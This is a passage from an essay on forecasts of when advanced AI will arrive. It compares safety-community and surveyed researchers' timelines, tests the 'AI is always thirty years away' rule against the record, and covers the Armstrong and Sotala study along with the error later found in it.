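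The groups also influence each other. Carlsmith mentions experts signing open letters and quitting their jobs as a good reason for others to become more worried. A researcher who read such letters in 2023 could have moved towards the safety community's dates without learning anything new about AI. If safety analysts then took the next survey as independent support, they would count their own opinion twice.

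Carlsmith warns against taking consistency too far. In 2021 he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. By his own rule, he should have thought such a large increase less than 50% likely. He doubts that new evidence justified all of the change, and thinks it may be better to admit that the first number was wrong. Similarly, a forecaster who discovers an error in a predicted date should correct it immediately, even if the correction looks bad by the standards of the old forecast.

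### Is AI always thirty years away?

Critics of timelines often suspect that forecasters keep placing advanced AI the same number of years away, with little regard for evidence. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky raised this suspicion about Cotra's report, citing a rule he attributes to the writer Charles Platt that people always put advanced AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050, exactly thirty years away.

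In Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy replies that Cotra's method would have given about 2050 in earlier years too. This is a good reply to Platt, because a 2010 forecast of 2050 would have been forty years ahead, but it doesn't show that 2050 was right. Yudkowsky answers that people keep trying forecasts of this kind and that they have never worked. He expects that two years before the end of the world, another one will put AGI thirty years away.

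The survey results don't fit Platt's rule, which predicts that the date will move a year later every year. From 2016 to 2022 the surveys' date stayed near 2060 while the years remaining fell from 45 to 37, and by late 2024 the number had fallen to 18. In Cotra's forecasts, the years remaining fell from 30 to 18 in two years. Older forecasts don't fit the rule well either. Moravec's date was 22 years away in 1988, and his new date in 1999 was 41 years away.

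Most of the forecasts lie between 15 and 45 years ahead, so a few are bound to be close to thirty. In 2026, for example, after accounting for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the experts on the LEAP panel gave a median of about 2057, which is 31 years away.

A forecaster who always put AI thirty years away would not necessarily be biased. If AI had the same chance of arriving every year, about 2.3%, a rational forecaster's median would stay thirty years ahead until it arrived, just as a uranium atom that has survived for a century is no closer to decaying. This reasoning does not apply to Cotra's forecast, because her model measures progress towards a fixed amount of computation. If progress matches the model's projections, the forecast date should stay the same as the years remaining decrease.

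Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested a similar rule on older forecasts, the popular belief that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. A forecaster who predicts AI at that distance can claim to be working on something important without much risk of being proved wrong before their career ends. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and Armstrong reduced each of the 95 that gave a timeline to a single date.

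Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the belief that forecasters tend to put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) fell in that range. So did 13 of the other 33, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert result weak evidence, which seems right, since two thirds of those predictions fell outside the range. They found no support for the belief that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

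Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet column they used recorded how someone reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

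Armstrong then divided the predictions by type of forecaster, as reported in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He described the data as incredibly sparse, but thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, much as safety analysts gave earlier dates than surveyed researchers in 2020. In both cases, the earlier dates came from the people most committed to the subject.

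Selection probably explains part of this. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, points out that people who publish predictions about AI are often those who already think it deserves their time. A survey also reaches other people. In the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, most of whom seem to have thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Several people who published predictions before 1980 gave dates that were too early.

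Platt's thirty years therefore doesn't describe recent forecasts, but the 15-to-25-year range is harder to dismiss. Cotra's median in 2022 and the surveyed researchers' median in late 2024 were both 18 years away. Both may have been in that range only temporarily, as Cotra and the AI Futures Project have since given dates less than ten years away, though for easier milestones. If the next few surveys all put HLMI about 18 years ahead, there would be much more reason to suspect that researchers choose a comfortable distance.

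### Ahead, late, or now too early

The order of the revisions gives some support to the view that safety forecasters were ahead. The combined forecast in the LessWrong thread was 2047 in August 2020, a date the survey median did not reach until October 2023. Cotra's median was 2040 in August 2022, and the researchers' median came within two years of that in December 2024. On this reading, the researchers needed to see ChatGPT before they accepted what some safety analysts had already worked out.

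However, the two groups were forecasting different milestones, and their agreement doesn't make either date correct. Karnofsky's 2060 forecast is also part of the safety community's record. If people in the community gave a wide range of dates, some of those dates were likely to be close to the researchers' next forecast. Cotra's revision is better evidence than a chance match, because she published her reasons before ChatGPT appeared. But she also said most of her friends believed in short timelines, so her early revision isn't purely a sign of foresight.

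Other people think both groups' dates were too late, and that the difference between 2050 and 2060 hardly matters. Astral Codex Ten describes Cotra's premises as impressively correct but her conclusion as twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. The surveyed researchers' dates for some mathematical tasks also look decades too late. On this view, even Cotra's revised date of 2040 was too late, and forecasters whose 2021 estimates were around 2030, such as Kokotajlo, deserve the credit.

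Later dates were defensible given what people knew at the time. One reader of Carlsmith's essay recalled an argument from around 2018 to 2021 that either AGI would come before 2025 or progress would stall. OpenAI had reported that computation in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, and at that rate a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025. The true doubling time was probably six to ten months, which left much more room for growth. People who followed the evidence closely could therefore have expected a long delay because of a bad measurement.

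The claim that both groups' dates were too late also can't be confirmed yet. Cotra's date is "twenty years too late" only if transformative AI arrives in the 2030s.

Both groups' dates may now be too early. ChatGPT could have made general AI feel closer than the evidence justified. Many earlier predictions in the field proved too early, including Moravec's date of 2010 and the machine learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would replace radiologists within five years. More recently, AI progressed more slowly during 2025 than *AI 2027* projected, and the surveyed researchers' earlier forecasts about robots tended to be too optimistic.

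The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines repeatedly during 2026 because AI systems improved faster than its forecasters expected. This is evidence against the view that they were simply carried away by ChatGPT, since progress would then more often have been slower than they forecast.

The two groups could have moved their dates too far by very different amounts. The project's forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so evidence against them could appear within about a year. The researchers' median for HLMI is 2042, and slow progress in 2027 would hardly change it. One of the project's forecasters said in advance that a year of new data should shrink their uncertainty on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily increase it if AI turned out to be further away. If AI doesn't arrive in 2027, a forecaster who expected it then has to spread the remaining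 probability over many more years, so their new date should be both later and less certain.
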